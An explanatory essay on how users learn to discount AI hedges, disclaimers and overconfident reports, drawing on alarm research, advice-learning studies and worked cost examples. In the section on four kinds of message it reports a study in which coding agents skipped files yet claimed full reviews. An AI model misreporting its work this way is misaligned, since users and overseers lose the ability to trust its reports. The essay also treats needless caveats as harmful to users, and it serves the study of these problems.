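# How users learn to discount AI hedges, and when honest uncertainty stops being heard

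## What a hedge tells a user and how it can stop telling anything

AI assistants often indicate how far to trust their answers, with comments such as "I'm not certain about this", "please confirm with a professional" or "everything now works". People who use an assistant daily form an opinion of these comments and adjust for them, much as they would for a timid or boastful colleague. Researchers disagree about whether this adjustment recovers most of the information the wording could have conveyed or leaves warnings that no longer change what anyone does.

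A woman who sells second-hand electronics online might ask an assistant about postage rates, customs forms and the wording of refunds. Nearly every answer ends by advising her to confirm the details with the carrier. She does so for the first week or two, finds the answers right, and stops. After a month she no longer reads the advice. Then she asks whether a loudspeaker with a built-in battery can go by air. The answer is little better than a guess, but it ends with the same advice, and the parcel comes back ten days later. She couldn't tell from the warning that this answer was less reliable, because the forty good answers before it had carried the same one.

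Developers regard the habit as a fault. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats" among the things that make an assistant annoying and less useful. The bigger problem here is that the seller needed one of the forty-one warnings and could not tell which one.

### Four kinds of message

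A hedge is wording that marks a statement as uncertain, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "it might be". To judge how much doubt a hedge expresses, a listener has to know something about the speaker. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the linguistics and points out that people also hedge to be polite, particularly towards someone of higher status, and to limit the blame if the claim turns out false. Hedging words are also imprecise. In the studies the paper cites, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

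A disclaimer is a standard caution attached to answers whether or not they are doubtful, like the line about confirming with the carrier. That line may be true, since carriers do change their rules, but it doesn't help a user decide which answer to look up. Whether a caution is a hedge or a disclaimer depends more on how it is used than on its wording. "I might be wrong about this" is a hedge when it appears on some answers but becomes a disclaimer when it appears on all of them.

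When an assistant refuses to answer, the user has no claim to weigh and often cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its developer has ruled the subject out.

The opposite fault is the over-optimistic report, which claims more success, or more complete work, than the assistant's own record supports. It matters more as people hand over whole jobs and read only the final summary. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. A user who reads "all files reviewed" at the end of every job is in much the same position as the seller with her line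 about the carrier, except that this fixed message errs towards confidence.

People stop acting on such messages in two ways that look alike from outside. A user who discounts a hedge or a boast reads it but gives it less weight than its words suggest, because of what she believes about the speaker. She can repeat a caution afterwards and explain why she didn't act on it. A user who has habituated no longer notices the message, and may not recall that there was one. The seller went from discounting to habituation. She concluded, on fair evidence, that the line was no guide to anything, so she had no reason to keep reading it.

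Discounting and habituation also call for different remedies. If an assistant starts choosing more carefully when to hedge, a user who discounts its hedges but still reads them may notice the improvement. A habituated user will miss it, and changing how the hedges look or where they appear may help her more than making them more accurate.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties decide how much a user could learn from an assistant's expressions of confidence, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose the seller asks 100 questions. The assistant has a weak basis for 30 of its answers, and 15 of those are wrong. It has a stronger basis for the other 70, and 7 of those are wrong. Suppose also that something in the model distinguishes the two groups, but not the right answers from the wrong ones within each group.

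Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated assistant says it is "90% sure" of each answer in a batch, nine in ten of those answers are right. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the particular numbers or words the assistant uses.

An assistant can be well calibrated without separating the answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong. In the example, 78 of the 100 answers are right, so an assistant that attached "78% sure" to every one would be perfectly calibrated, but the seller would not learn which to look up. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6, and argues that evaluations should therefore put discrimination ahead of calibration. An assistant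 can also discriminate well while being badly calibrated. If it says "99% sure" on the sound answers, where the true figure is 90%, and "80% sure" on the shaky ones, where it is 50%, it still separates the two groups as cleanly as the true figures would.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with a score called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer carries more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 means the wrong answer always carries more doubt, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If the seller's assistant hedges the 30 shaky answers and no others, the score is about 0.74. It is well below 1 because 7 of the unhedged answers are wrong and half of the hedged ones are right.

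### What a well-placed hedge is worth

The user's gain depends on how much trouble checking and missed errors cause. In this example, looking up an answer takes the seller 3 units of trouble and always exposes an error, while an error she misses causes her 10 units. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the chance of error is above 30%, because 10 times that chance is then more than 3.

Without guidance, she faces an error rate of 22%. That is below 30%, so her best policy is to check nothing and accept 22 errors, at a cost of 220. Checking everything would cost 300.

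Now suppose the assistant hedges only the shaky answers. Half of the hedged answers are wrong, so she checks all 30, which uses 90 units. One in ten of the plain answers is wrong, so she leaves those unchecked and loses 70 units to the 7 errors among them. Her total is 160, which is 60 units less than without the hedge, even though the assistant knows no more than before and never identifies any particular answer as wrong.

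The arithmetic assumes that a check never fails, that all 100 questions matter equally, and that she knows the error rates behind the wording. The last assumption is a strong one, and much of the dispute over hedging is about whether real users ever learn those rates.

### Three distortions: shift, blur and constant

A shift moves every expression of confidence up or down but keeps the order. Suppose the assistant overstates its doubt, giving a 50% chance of error for sound answers and 80% for shaky ones. A user who believes these figures finds every answer above the 30% threshold for checking, so she checks them all and pays 300. A user who knows about the overstatement reads "50%" as 10% and "80%" as 50%, checks only the 30 shaky answers, and pays 160, the same as if the figures had been accurate. The same correction works for an overconfident assistant that states a 1% chance of error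 for sound answers and 20% for shaky ones. The trusting user checks nothing and pays 220, while the informed user again pays 160. Translating stated confidence into the real chance that an answer is right is called recalibration, and it can fully correct for a shift.

Users can adjust for an overcautious assistant as long as it hedges more strongly on less reliable answers. But language can express only so many degrees of doubt, so an assistant that keeps growing more cautious will eventually attach its strongest hedge to sound answers too. Users then can't tell from its hedges which answers are more reliable.

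A blur mixes doubtful and sound answers under the same wording. Suppose the assistant hedges all 30 shaky answers and also 50 of the sound ones, 5 of which are wrong. Of the 80 hedged answers, 20 are wrong, or 25%. Of the 20 plain answers, 2 are wrong, or 10%. The hedge is still informative, since a hedged answer is two and a half times as likely to be wrong as a plain one. But 25% is below the 30% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so a sensible user who knows all this checks nothing and loses 220, the same as if there were no hedges. If she checked the 80 hedged answers, she would lose 260. Knowing the assistant's rule doesn't help her, because all 80 answers carry the same "I'm not sure" and she can't tell which 30 are the shaky ones.

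Starting from the well-placed hedge, each extra hedge on a sound answer leaves her 2 units worse off, because she spends 3 units on a check that spares her an expected loss of 1 (a tenth of 10). Ten extra hedges bring the total to 180, and twenty bring it to 200. At thirty, the hedged group holds 60 answers, 18 of them wrong (30%), and the total is 220. From then on she does at least as well by ignoring hedges, so she stops acting on them and additional ones do her no further harm.

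A hedge is a constant message if it appears on every answer. When all 100 answers carry one, the error rate among hedged answers is the overall rate of 22%, and she checks nothing and loses 220. Even knowing the assistant's habits perfectly doesn't help her. She could learn the overall error rate by keeping a tally, but she could do that without the hedges. Economists use the term "pooling" for sending one message in cases the speaker could tell apart, and here the pooling is complete because every answer gets the same message.

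Hedges from real assistants can also be a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail removed. Two raters marked the models' unprompted hedges. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, with an AUROC of 0.56, close to the 0.57 of the seller's blurred assistant in the invented example. The error rates were high partly because half the prompts lacked something the question needed. The hedges were also uninformative for a different reason, since these models left three quarters of their wrong answers unhedged, while the seller's assistant hedged too many good answers.

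### Losing information and losing influence

In the blurred case, a statistician with a long enough record would find that hedged answers fail more often, but the seller would find that the hedge never changes what she should do. A hedge loses its statistical information when the chance of error is the same with it as without it. It loses its influence when the chances differ but both fall on the same side of the point at which the user would act. This loss of influence can happen long before the information is gone. In the example, the hedge has no influence once the assistant has hedged 30 of the sound answers, but it carries some information until the assistant has hedged all 70.

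So a hedge matters only to users whose break-even point lies between the error rate of the hedged answers and that of the plain ones. For the well-placed hedge, that range runs from 10% to 50%, which includes a great many people. Blurring narrows it to between 10% and 25%, so the hedge no longer matters to the seller at 30%. It still matters to a second seller with more expensive stock, for whom an uncaught error costs 15. Checking is worthwhile for her when the error rate is above 20%, so she should check the blurred assistant's hedged answers and leave the plain ones unchecked.

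| How the assistant hedges | Error rate, more doubtful / less doubtful wording | AUROC | Cost to an informed user if an error costs 10 | Cost if an error costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 30 shaky answers | 50% / 10% | 0.74 | 160 | 195 |
| Doubt overstated throughout, order kept (shift) | 50% / 10% | 0.74 | 160 | 195 |
| The 30 shaky and 50 sound answers (blur) | 25% / 10% | 0.57 | 220 | 270 |
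| Every answer (constant) | 22% for all | 0.50 | 220 | 300 |

The blur and the constant message are equally useless to the first seller. To the second, the blur is worth 30 units more than the constant message but 75 units less than a well-placed hedge. Whether a hedge works therefore depends on the reader's stakes.

A hedge can also stop affecting what a user does when unhedged answers are too unreliable to leave unchecked. At the error rates that Sadi and colleagues measured, even unhedged answers fail more than 30% of the time, so a user with the first seller's costs should check every answer, hedged or not. She would be right to ignore the hedge, and this time ignoring it would mean more checking.

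An experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests how much the placement of hedges matters. When the researchers, who knew the right answers, hedged every wrong turn and no correct ones, participants' acceptance of the wrong turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. Hedges triggered by the model's own uncertainty fell on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. That put 69% of them on errors, a far better record than that of the seller's blurred assistant. Acceptance of the wrong turns then dropped by about 16 percentage points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size, so these hedges may have had a weaker effect or none.

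The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, advises voicing uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". Applied exactly, that rule would put hedges on the seller's 30 shaky answers and none on the other 70. However, the effect of each hedge depends on where the others go. A hedge on a sound answer looks harmless when someone judges that answer by itself, since the answer does have a one in ten chance of being wrong, but 30 of these hedges are enough to make the 30 that the seller needed useless.

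### Where the four views part

Four lines of research give different accounts of what users do in the seller's position. Researchers who study alarms and automation argue that people who keep getting needless warnings learn to ignore warnings, including justified ones. Psychologists who study how people learn from advisers are more hopeful, because they find that someone who sees how an adviser's claims turn out can learn to correct for a steady bias. Studies of how people read AI confidence suggest that many users never learn to make this correction and take the wording at face value. Economists who model cheap talk, which is any message the speaker loses nothing by sending and the listener cannot verify on receipt, focus on the speaker's incentives. They expect listeners to disregard a caution that the speaker would have issued in any case.

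These views predict different costs for the seller if her assistant overstates its doubt but still ranks its answers correctly from most to least certain. If people learn to correct for the overstatement, her costs should drift towards 160. If they take the words at face value, she will go on paying 300. If repeated needless warnings lead her to ignore the hedges, she will lose a ranking she could have used, and her costs will end at 220. The economists would first ask why a developer blamed for confident errors but not for needless cautions would preserve that ranking.

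Much depends on whether current models' hedges track their errors, because users cannot recover a distinction that the wording doesn't contain. It also matters how often users find out that an answer was wrong, because without knowing outcomes they cannot learn how much weight to give a hedge. The effect of fixed disclaimers and frequent refusals is disputed too, since users might skip them harmlessly or might learn to skip everything near them as well. The last dispute is whether an assistant that hedged only the 30 shaky answers could persuade someone to check them after a year of using one that hedged less selectively.

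## The view that too many warnings teach people to ignore them

Psychologists were studying machines that warn too often decades before AI assistants appeared. Shlomo Breznitz argued in *Cry Wolf* (1984) that each false alarm makes people trust the next alarm less, until they respond late or not at all. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the neglect of automation that could have helped "disuse", and gave frequent false alarms as a common cause. By their account, the seller who stopped reading the advice about the carrier reacted as most operators do to frequent false alarms.

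Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, added a distinction that most later experiments test. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that a person can trust an alarm in two ways. Compliance is acting on the alarm when it sounds. Reliance, in this field, is taking no precautions until it sounds. For someone using an AI assistant, checking a hedged answer is compliance, and using an unhedged answer without checking it is reliance.

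In principle, people's compliance with alarms should be independent of their reliance on silence. Compliance should depend on how often alarms prove true, so false alarms should weaken it without affecting reliance. Missed dangers should weaken only reliance, which should depend on how often silence proves safe.

### Why most alarms are false

An alarm has to distinguish danger from normal operation, but some readings could come from either. A low threshold catches nearly every fault but often sounds the alarm when nothing is wrong, while raising it reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Designers have generally preferred low thresholds, according to *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005).

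As with the seller's checks, the right threshold for an alarm depends on how much a miss costs compared with a precaution. If a missed fault costs 20 times as much as an inspection, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of a fault is above 5%. An alarm at a 6% chance is then justified, although about 94 out of 100 such alarms will be false.

In an experiment in LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, students played road managers who decided, on each of 60 winter nights, whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. The best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid that followed this policy recommended salt on 45 nights, and on 29 of them (64%) there was no freeze. With the threshold at 40%, the aid recommended salt on only 15 nights. Eight of those warnings were false,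 and the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, compared with 2 at the 20% threshold.

Warning systems in real use have similar records. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that about 74% of US tornado warnings over a five-year period were false. In air traffic control, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of alerts about converging aircraft at high-altitude control centres were a nuisance, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings.

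### How a better model can make its hedges easier to ignore

Researchers call the share of warnings that prove justified the positive predictive value. For hedges, it is the share that accompany a wrong answer. It depends on three quantities: the error rate *e*, the share *h* of wrong answers that the assistant hedges, and the share *f* of right answers that it hedges. Hedged wrong answers make up *h* × *e* of all answers, and hedged right answers make up *f* × (1 − *e*), so

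positive predictive value = *h* × *e* / (*h* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)).

Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong, and hedges 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. About 17% of its hedged answers will be wrong (0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19)). If a new version gets only 1% wrong but hedges at the same rates, that share falls to about 4% (0.008 / (0.008 + 0.198)).

| In 1,000 answers | 5% wrong | 1% wrong, same hedging | 1% wrong, fewer needless hedges |
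|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 40 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 190 of 950 | 198 of 990 | 38 of 990 |
| Total hedges | 230 | 206 | 46 |
| Share of hedges on a wrong answer | 17% | 4% | 17% |
| Hedged answers to check for each error found | 6 | 26 | 6 |

The new version makes four fifths fewer errors, but the number of hedges falls by only a tenth because nearly all of the old version's hedges were on right answers. Both versions distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well (AUROC 0.80), so a developer who tracked only that score would see no problem. To keep its hedges as informative to the user as before, the new version would have to hedge fewer than 4% of its right answers instead of 20%.

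A user for whom missing an error is ten times as bad as having to check an answer should look up any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. She should therefore check the old version's hedged answers and ignore the new version's hedges. Ignoring them does her little harm on ordinary questions, since only 10 answers in 1,000 are now wrong. The danger is that she carries the habit over to a question where missing an error would be a hundred times as bad as checking. A hedged answer with a 4% chance of error is then well worth checking, but she no longer pays attention to hedges.

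Alarm researchers expect needless warnings to make people less responsive to warnings in general, and they have looked for this effect in the laboratory. A sensible user, by contrast, would ignore hedges on low-stakes questions but still act on them when the stakes were high.

### What happened in the laboratory

In the drone study, 39 student pilots flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while searching for targets on the ground and watching a set of gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm for the gauges, and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were 60% reliable. Over ten failures, one group's alarm went off falsely three times and missed one failure, while the other's went off falsely once and missed three.

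When the pilots had little else to do, every group caught every failure. The differences appeared when a failure came while they were busy inspecting a target:

| Alarm | Failures detected | Time to respond | Time until first look at the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s |
| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4 s |

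Pilots whose alarm tended to miss failures checked the gauges as promptly as those with a perfect alarm, presumably because its alerts nearly always signaled a real failure. Pilots whose alarm gave more false alerts took about four times as long to look, and they detected fewer than half as many failures as pilots with no alarm. The groups had only about ten pilots each, so the figures are rough, but the difference in response time between the two faulty alarms was unlikely to be due to chance.

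Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, then gave people far more experience of errors. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while monitoring a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, which went out of range on 40 of 80 trials. One faulty alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the other missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen showed whether they had responded correctly.

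False alarms reduced compliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts, but the students did not start ignoring the alarms. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm if their system was prone to false alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds if it was perfect. With the system prone to false alarms, they still agreed with 93% of the true alarms and accepted only 35% of the false ones, which suggests that they checked the gauge before answering.

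The false alarms also reduced reliance on silence, which Meyer's distinction does not predict. This alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge when it was quiet. But they seem to have kept looking at it, since they tracked worse during the quiet periods than the group with a perfect alarm. Misses lowered reliance on silence but not compliance.

One possible explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues tested a version of the task in which both errors were equally visible. Sixty students searched blurred images for a target digit after seeing a red light for "threat" or a green one for "no threat", and learned after every trial whether they had been right. Two of the groups differed in how reliable the red light was, but the green light was correct 90% of the time in both. People used the green light when the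 red one was correct 95% of the time, but gave it no weight when the red one was correct only 75% of the time.

If hedges work the same way, an assistant that hedges too many good answers will also make people doubt the answers it doesn't hedge. The student operators could resolve that doubt by checking a gauge on the same screen. But the seller would have to open the carrier's website for each answer, so she may not check much more often even if she trusts the assistant less.

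In experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. A user who did the same with the assistant in the earlier example would check about 40 of the old version's 230 hedged answers and find 7 of its 50 errors. With the new version, she would check 8 of 206 and find an error about once in every 3,000 answers. Matching is a poor strategy, because if one hedged answer is worth checking at those odds, so are all the others that look the same. But people who match will check less when a smaller share of hedged answers are wrong, even if checking all of them would still be worthwhile.

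### Where the effect failed to appear

Air traffic controllers receive many nuisance alerts, which makes them a good group in which to look for a cry-wolf effect. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records around 495 alerts from live operations, each warning that two aircraft were on course to pass too close. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with a range of 28% to 58% between control centres. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but there was no sign that their controllers ignored more of the true ones or responded to them later. In many cases the controllers had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

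A low response rate does not necessarily mean that people are disusing a warning system. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007) found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but a controller who can see that two aircraft will miss each other is right to do nothing. Controllers are trained and can see the evidence on the radar screen, so they can judge each alert separately instead of relying on the system's general reputation. Few people who ask a chatbot about customs rules can judge each warning this way.

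Driving studies complicate this view in a different way. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, showed 48 drivers short dashcam clips, half of which contained a hazard, and asked them to press a key if they saw one. In one block of trials, a beep sounded during half the clips. The presence or absence of the beep correctly indicated whether there was a hazard in 80% of clips for one group and 50%, no better than chance, for the other. Neither group spotted hazards faster or more accurately with the beep than without it. In a separate experiment, where every clip contained a hazard and so no beep could be false, the beeps had made drivers faster.

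An alarm that was right four times in five did no better here than one that was right half the time, so compliance did not follow validity. This is hard to reconcile with probability matching, but it also gives no reason to hope that people will tolerate some false alarms. Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms may matter more than the rate. Even the group with the more accurate alarm heard 20 false alarms in a session, while earlier simulator studies that found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates had used eight or fewer. If they are right, someone who uses an assistant all day could very quickly see enough false alarms to start ignoring its warnings. There are other explanations, though. The drivers were already about 93% accurate, which left the beep little room to help, and they may have stopped noticing it, as people do with security warnings on a screen.

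The other driving research that Song and Wolfe review is more encouraging. In several simulator studies, warnings with false-alarm rates above 20% still led drivers to brake sooner than they did with no warning. Drivers were also more forgiving of alarms they considered unnecessary than of alarms they considered false. A beep for a pedestrian who then stays on the pavement is unnecessary, but the driver can see what set it off. A beep on an empty road has no visible cause and reduces compliance more.

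Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that lower compliance can be worth accepting. Their student pilots complied less with an air traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms. However, a setting that produced four false alarms for every miss improved their overall performance, because misses were so harmful.

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) found that people followed a computer aid more closely when it gave more false alarms. Seventy students looked for mines in sonar images, and the aid drew a box around anything suspicious. The researchers kept the aid's accuracy at 83% of images but varied the kind of mistake it made. It raised a false alarm on 12% of the images without a mine at one setting and on 24% at the other.

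Participants who did not know the aid's false-alarm rate became readier to report a mine when it gave more false alarms, the opposite of a cry-wolf effect. The researchers told a second group the rate in advance, and that group's readiness hardly changed as the rate did. The second group also trusted the aid more, though they were no better at finding mines. Unlike the students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, nobody here learned during the main task whether a response had been right, and people who don't recognise false alarms are unlikely to trust the aid less because of them.

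### Weather warnings and the size of the effect

Tornado warnings provide evidence from the general public. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm records. It estimated that, with other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false warnings raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. These effects are large, but the study measured casualties, not whether anyone had ignored a warning.

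Trainor and colleagues conducted 804 telephone interviews within weeks of 17 severe-weather events and compared the answers with each county's false-alarm record. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything in response to the warning. They estimated that an increase of 10 percentage points in a county's false-alarm ratio lowered the odds of taking some protective action by about 18%, and the odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, by about 39%.

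Yet the same people had little idea how often their local warnings were false. On a scale of 1 to 10, 65% rated the frequency of false alarms as 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was over 50% in most of the areas. Their ratings did not predict what they did, and in the full statistical model the official ratio did not predict their ratings. Either experience had changed their behaviour without their consciously counting false alarms, or the counties differed in some other way that the study did not measure. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods had mostly found no cry-wolf effect, and *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, also provides evidence against the idea that false alarms have made the public complacent.

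The road-salting experiment gives a cleaner estimate because LeClerc could set the false-alarm rate. Among the 354 students in the analysis, average trust in the forecasts rose from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale as the share of false warnings fell from 68% to 53%. Compliance was highest at the two middle settings and lowest at the setting with the fewest false warnings, where the aid missed most of the freezing nights. Moving from the best threshold of 20% to a slightly stricter 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the work, described the cry-wolf effect as significant but moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

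Stating the chance of freezing alongside the advice helped more than cutting false alarms. At the 20% threshold, it reduced the average expected cost of the students' decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night, and the students followed the advice more often. Following the advice perfectly would have cost $920 a night. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, an experiment with a similar choice between a precaution and a gamble, found that probabilities were better than flat recommendations at getting people to take the precaution. The flat recommendations sounded certain, which made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect.

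### From alarms to hedges

The positive-predictive-value calculation applies to hedges unchanged, because it depends only on how often the assistant is wrong and which answers it hedges. The behavioural findings are harder to transfer, because an alarm prompts someone to act now, while a hedge qualifies an answer the user already has. In the drone study, the harm came largely from delay, as a busy pilot took 16 seconds to look at a gauge, whereas someone asking about customs forms can usually spare an hour to check the answer.

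Alarm researchers also count hesitation as a failure of compliance, but it may be the right response to a hedge. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had come to distrust their alarm, so they looked at the gauge before they responded. A good hedge should likewise lead the user to check the evidence before she relies on the answer. Checking took those students about a second, though. The user has to look somewhere else, and if she ignores the hedge she still has an answer that is probably right, so she has more reason to skip the check than they had.

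Hedges also differ from tornado sirens, which are false alarms whenever no tornado comes. "I'm about 80% sure" is not a mistake just because the answer is correct, so not every hedge on a right answer should be counted as a false alarm. A hedge that states a probability is closer to the forecasts that helped LeClerc's road managers. Users might also tolerate a hedge that gives its reason, such as "the limit for lithium batteries changed recently and I may have the old one", as drivers tolerate unnecessary alarms, although none of these studies tested such wording.

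It is also unclear whether today's assistants are more like alarms that miss failures or alarms that go off falsely. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested gave three quarters of their wrong answers without a hedge, which makes them more like the alarms that miss failures. Operators of those alarms kept responding promptly when the alarm sounded and became wary when it was silent. They could do so because they knew about the misses. The sonar participants who knew neither the aid's setting nor which of their responses were wrong shifted their responses along with the aid's.

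## The view that people learn to correct for a steady bias

Psychologists who study advice often regard discounting as a skill, whereas alarm researchers treat it as a problem when an operator gives warnings less weight. If a colleague always makes a job sound harder than it is, the people who work with her learn to adjust for that and come close to what she actually knows. On this view, an assistant that hedges too much does little harm as long as it does so predictably, because users can correct for it. Some economic models reach a similar result, in which all speakers exaggerate and all listeners allow for it.

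The arithmetic is right for a shift, which keeps the assistant's doubts in the same order, but the seller who corrected for a shift already knew its size. The optimists need to show that people can work out the correction just from seeing how an adviser's claims turn out.

### Fifty rounds with a miscalibrated AI

The most direct evidence that people can learn to correct for a steady bias comes from *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online for a task with 50 rounds. In each round, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then gave its answer on which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score rounded to the nearest 10%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately whether they were correct. They earned a one-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

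The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder didn't help. Participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's stated confidence related to whether it was right. Nobody told them what that relation was, or how accurate the AI was overall.

The AI was right half the time for everyone, but different groups saw different confidence scores. The standard AI typically stated about 73% when it was right and 27% when it was wrong. The overconfident one gave higher figures in both cases, and the underconfident one gave lower ones. The last version was more likely to be right when its stated confidence was lower.

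| AI | Typical confidence when right / when wrong | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% / 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% / 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% / 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% / 73% | 42% | 69% |

By the last ten rounds, people with the overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as people with the standard one. Users of the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. In the last ten rounds they also accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had not simply become sceptical of everything it said.

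Participants found the reversed AI much harder to use. Its scores were exactly as informative as the standard AI's, since anyone who read 30% as 70% and 70% as 30% would have done equally well. Participants improved, but 44% of them did not get above 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

### How the correction works

Li and Steyvers fitted a model to these judgements to find out what people had changed in their reading of the scores. The model uses log-odds, a way of writing a probability *p* as the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has about 0.41 and 90% about 2.20, while probabilities below 50% have negative log-odds. The model assumes that a person translates the AI's stated confidence into a perceived chance of being right by a straight line on this scale:

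log-odds of perceived accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of stated confidence.

The intercept *b* is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers her reading of every score. The slope *w* is her sensitivity to confidence, or how much her reading changes when the AI states 90% instead of 60%. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes each score at face value. Someone with *w* = 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative *w* trusts an answer less when the AI states higher confidence.

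People facing the overconfident AI began with a *b* of about 0.62 and a *w* of about 0.55. When it stated 60%, the log-odds of their perceived accuracy were 0.62 + 0.55 × 0.41, or about 0.84, which is a probability of 70%. By the fiftieth round, *b* had fallen to about −1.9 and *w* had risen to about 2.8. For the same stated 60%, the log-odds were now −1.9 + 2.8 × 0.41, or about −0.77, which is a probability of 32%.

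The table repeats this calculation for other scores to show the full translation. The last column gives the share of answers with each score that were actually right, calculated from the distributions that generated the scores.

| Overconfident AI states | Read at first as | Read at the end as | Really right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | under 1% |
| 60% | 70% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 75% | 62% | 26% |
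| 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 86% | 99% | over 99% |

At first, a ten-point difference in the AI's confidence moved people's estimates by only five or six points. By the end, an increase from 60% to 70% moved them by 30 points. So these users discounted the general level of the AI's confidence but paid far more attention to changes in it. This is the best answer the optimists have to the fear that people who discount an AI's confidence will end up ignoring it.

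Still, the correction was incomplete. Answers given with 60% confidence were almost always wrong, yet people judged them correct about a third of the time. They also leaned towards accepting answers at 70%, most of which were wrong. They began to favour accepting answers at about 66% confidence, when the best threshold was about 73%. Some of this gap may come from the model, which treats how often people answered "correct" as the accuracy they perceived. Under that assumption, a participant who believed that 60% meant a one-in-three chance looks the same as one who knew better but sometimes guessed.

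The model also describes how people get from the first reading to the last. After each round, the person's prediction error is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the accuracy she had perceived. She moves *b* by a fraction of that error, and *w* by a fraction of the error multiplied by the log-odds of the stated confidence. Psychologists call this a Rescorla–Wagner rule, after a 1972 theory of how animals learn from reward.

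Suppose the overconfident AI states 60% in the first round and is wrong. The participant had perceived a 70% chance, so her error is −0.70. When the AI was wrong, people in this group moved *b* by 0.46 times the error, so hers falls from 0.62 to 0.30. They moved *w* by only 0.05 times the error times the log-odds, so hers hardly changes. She'll read the next 60% as about 63%.

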